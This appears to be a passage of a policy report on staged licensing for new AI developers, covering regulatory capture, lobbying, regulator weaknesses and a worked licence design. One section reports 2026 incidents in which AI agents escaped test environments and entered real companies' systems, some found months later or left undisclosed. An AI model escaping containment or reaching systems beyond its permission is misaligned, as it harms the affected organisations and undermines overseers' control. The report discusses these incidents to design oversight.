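The legal paper *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that licensing would create an insurmountable barrier for many would-be entrants and entrench existing companies. The argument became much more prominent in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace of development. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that the two companies could slow down without anyone's permission. He wrote that insisting on their preferred rules first would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces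 the post).

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites policy analyst Adam Thierer's observation that AI incumbents often write the rules, because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to them for help. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that heavy regulation would strangle new companies "in the cradle". It also questions the independence of the outside evaluators, and puts Anthropic's payments to one of them, Accenture, at $1 billion over five years.

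Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. That record is a warning, but the Board had to judge whether the public needed another airline as well as whether the applicant could run one. Congress began dismantling those economic controls in 1978 but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's safety certificates, and new airlines such as People Express soon started flying. An AI law could avoid the Board's mistake by forbidding the regulator to consider whether the market needs another developer.

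Large developers try to influence the rules. Spending on AI lobbying in the United States reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, the most either had spent in a quarter (Axios' *AI+ Government*).

The totals don't show what the money was for. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that in June the industry pressed Congress about the patchwork of state and local laws. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that by September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards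 for auditors (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). WLRN reported that President Trump dismissed such calls, asking when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

This is good evidence that incumbents seek influence, but not that they are using it to keep newcomers out. The FRONTIER Act, parts of which OpenAI's lobbyists reportedly support, puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. Under a probationary licence, newcomers would instead face closer supervision than established developers. An incumbent that wanted to slow its rivals would therefore have more reason to support probation than to support any of the main bills of 2026.

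The danger would grow if incumbents ran the licensing body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry self-regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government agency. But if it decided on probationary licences, incumbents could help decide whether newcomers may compete with them, so the body's board would need a majority of outsiders.

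### How staged licences could wave careless newcomers through

Staged licensing can also become too lenient. Provisional approval tends to become routine, as it did for American drugs that stayed on sale even though their confirmatory trials were overdue. An official who has lifted three holds without trouble will expect to lift the fourth.

By then, the money already spent will also put pressure on the regulator to approve the applicant, as with a nearly finished reactor. Chips for Applicant B's planned run would cost about $2.8 billion to rent. Suppose that, with no change in the rules, this pressure reduces the chance of catching a careless company at the second of two independent checks from 75 to 50 per cent. The expected number of careless applicants who pass, out of four, then doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

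Regulators may also lack the experts to resist. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5 per cent of Americans with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 15 per cent of all American workers. Experts also need computing power. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warned that only people with access to AI chips can do the research needed to hold the labs accountable.

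*Certified Safe* suggests, as one remedy, passing much of the work to applicants, for example by getting automated tests from developers the regulator trusts more. That would save staff, but it is risky. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A new AI developer has done even less than Boeing to earn such trust.

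Politicians may want the newcomer to succeed as a national champion. German politicians celebrated Wirecard, a payments company, as a home-grown technology success. When journalists reported suspicious accounts in 2019, the financial regulator banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. An American AI company could attract similar protection by promising to keep the country ahead of China.

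Informal decisions make such favours easier. Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise the informal negotiations that ended the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, and want Congress to create an expert agency instead. The White House has not published its reasons. An agency could still be pressured, but if it had to publish its reasons, outsiders could see when it made an exception.

### Whether newcomers are the right target

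The most serious objection to probation for newcomers is that the known cases of AI agents entering outside systems without permission in 2026 involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all had far more money and experience than a typical entrant.

| Company | When it happened | How the model got out | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Agents escaped an isolated test | After others had contained the intrusion |
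| Anthropic | From April | A test environment had internet access by mistake | Its own review in July |
| Google | May | The same | Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July |
| Meta | Not disclosed | The same | Not disclosed |

The table uses Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) for OpenAI and Meta, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* for Google. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's first three cases, and Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports a fourth. OpenAI's review went much further back than the July breach. By late September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

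Newcomers' absence from this list doesn't show that they are safer, because they run far fewer tests. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a review of 141,006 evaluations, about one in 47,000. At that rate, a newcomer that ran 5,000 similar evaluations would have only a 10 per cent chance of an incident.

Defenders of probation can also reply that newcomers have fewer people to notice a breach and are less likely to disclose one. The evidence for the first point is indirect but fairly good. Anthropic's incidents began in April, but it found them only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) quotes Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official: "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them".

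Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that its monitoring had not properly covered tests run by other companies. Anthropic also admits that by spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. A hundred and fifty engineers would be three quarters of A's staff and nearly twice C's entire staff. A newcomer has fewer systems to watch, but it could easily overlook similar problems.

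The claim about disclosure has much less support. Nobody appears to have compared how often new and established developers report incidents, and Google's case counts against the claim. Google is one of the world's richest companies, and it too chose not to disclose its incidents publicly. It told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't thought they warranted disclosure, because they did no harm and the model stopped once it identified the systems as real (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*).

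The incidents are therefore a strong argument against licensing only newcomers. Rules on containment, monitoring and incident reporting should apply to every developer that runs capable agents, with closer inspection during probation for those without a track record. Sacks's objection to using evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier" is fair for companies with weak models, but it doesn't apply to B, whose planned run is 20 times the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

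A regulator should judge a newcomer's incidents by how quickly the company finds them, whom it tells and what it fixes. If any escape counted as proof of carelessness, all four large developers would have failed.

### One licence, three applicants

The illustrative licence below combines the holds, caps, staff and inspections from earlier sections.

| Stage | Cap | Staff | Inspection | Test for moving on |
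|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Small test models only | Chief safety officer and three other named heads in post | One announced visit and one surprise visit | Outside experts can't break out of the training environment |
| Training | The planned run only, with no internet access | As many safety staff as the earlier formula requires | Two resident inspectors, with model tests at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each doubling | The model is below the next capability milestone or has the safeguards for it |
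| Staff use | 50 employees and a list of permitted tools | A deputy on duty at any hour who can disconnect the model | Three surprise drills a week | Staff pass 12 drills in a row and report at least 90 per cent of near misses |
| Selected users | 10,000 vetted users | People who investigate misuse | Specialists visit every quarter | Outside experts can't defeat the safeguards in agreed tests |
| General release | No release of weights | The same | Fewer visits if the record is good | The regulator decides on a full licence between months 24 and 36 |

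The regulator would have 30 days for each of the four decisions before general release, and a developer that failed could try once more. Training would continue during the model tests unless a result was far above the developer's forecast or the model might have reached a milestone. If every decision took the full 30 days, the total delay would be about four months, and the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete would double in that time.

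| Applicant | Condition that matters most | Condition that is mostly wasted | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model tests during training | Limit on users | Wrongful block |
| B | Safety staff with power to stop work | The earliest model tests | Wrongful pass |
| C | List of permitted tools | Compute checks and resident inspectors | Wrongful block, or wrongful pass if the regulator exempts it |

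A would face model tests on about days 29 and 58 of its 87-day run, early enough for the regulator to pause the run if the model was becoming dangerous. The limit on users has no effect while A has no customers. A's experienced staff make carelessness less likely, but the company spends $100 million a month with no revenue, so a four-month wait would cost it $400 million. The regulator could shorten the delay by examining A's evidence during the run.

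At the hiring rate assumed earlier, B would need 14 months to fill its 65 safety posts, and frontier task length would grow about elevenfold in that time. B will ask the regulator to accept a hiring plan instead, and with $600 million in yearly revenue it can afford to keep pressing for a long time. Accepting the plan would be the easiest way for the regulator to make a wrongful pass. A smaller first run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be a better compromise. It would require only 45 safety staff, and if secondees filled a third of those posts, B could start in five months and begin to build a record. The first two model tests in B's full run would add little, because they would fall only about a week apart, on about days 7 and 15.

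C would never reach the first compute check. The limit of 10,000 users is also a poor fit, because it doesn't restrict how many agents each user runs. The important factors are which systems those agents can reach and whether C can disconnect them. Two resident inspectors would be excessive for 80 employees, so C would need the combined posts and remote log reviews suggested earlier. Exempting C altogether because it is small would leave agents built on a near-frontier model unsupervised.

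### Ranking the designs

The designs in the table are ordered from the most likely to block careful newcomers to the most likely to approve careless ones. The order is a judgement based on the arithmetic and cases above, since nobody has tried these designs on AI developers.

| Design | Error it tends to cause | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone without a record | Wrongful block | Stops all 16 careful applicants in the example |
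| Long holds, with a licence that lapses if the regulator is late | Wrongful block | Officials can refuse by doing nothing |
| The same staff numbers for every developer | Mostly wrongful block | Too heavy for C and too light for B |
| Stages with short deadlines, second attempts and a final date | Either, but less often | Careful developers can recover from a bad result, and weak ones can't stay on probation for ever |
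| Fixed compute cap alone | Wrongful block at first, wrongful pass later | Better methods loosen the cap, and C barely notices it |
| Duties based on revenue and spending together | Mostly wrongful pass | Leaves A in the lowest tier |
| Provisional licence that the regulator can renew without limit | Wrongful pass | The regulator never has to refuse anyone |
| Full licence by default if the regulator is late | Wrongful pass | A careless developer gains by answering slowly |

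A badly run system could make both errors at once. If officials held small applicants to every deadline but kept renewing the licence of a politically favoured developer, the overall approval rate might still look reasonable. The regulator should therefore publish its decisions and waiting times by size of developer, so that outsiders can see whether companies like C are waiting while companies like B are approved.
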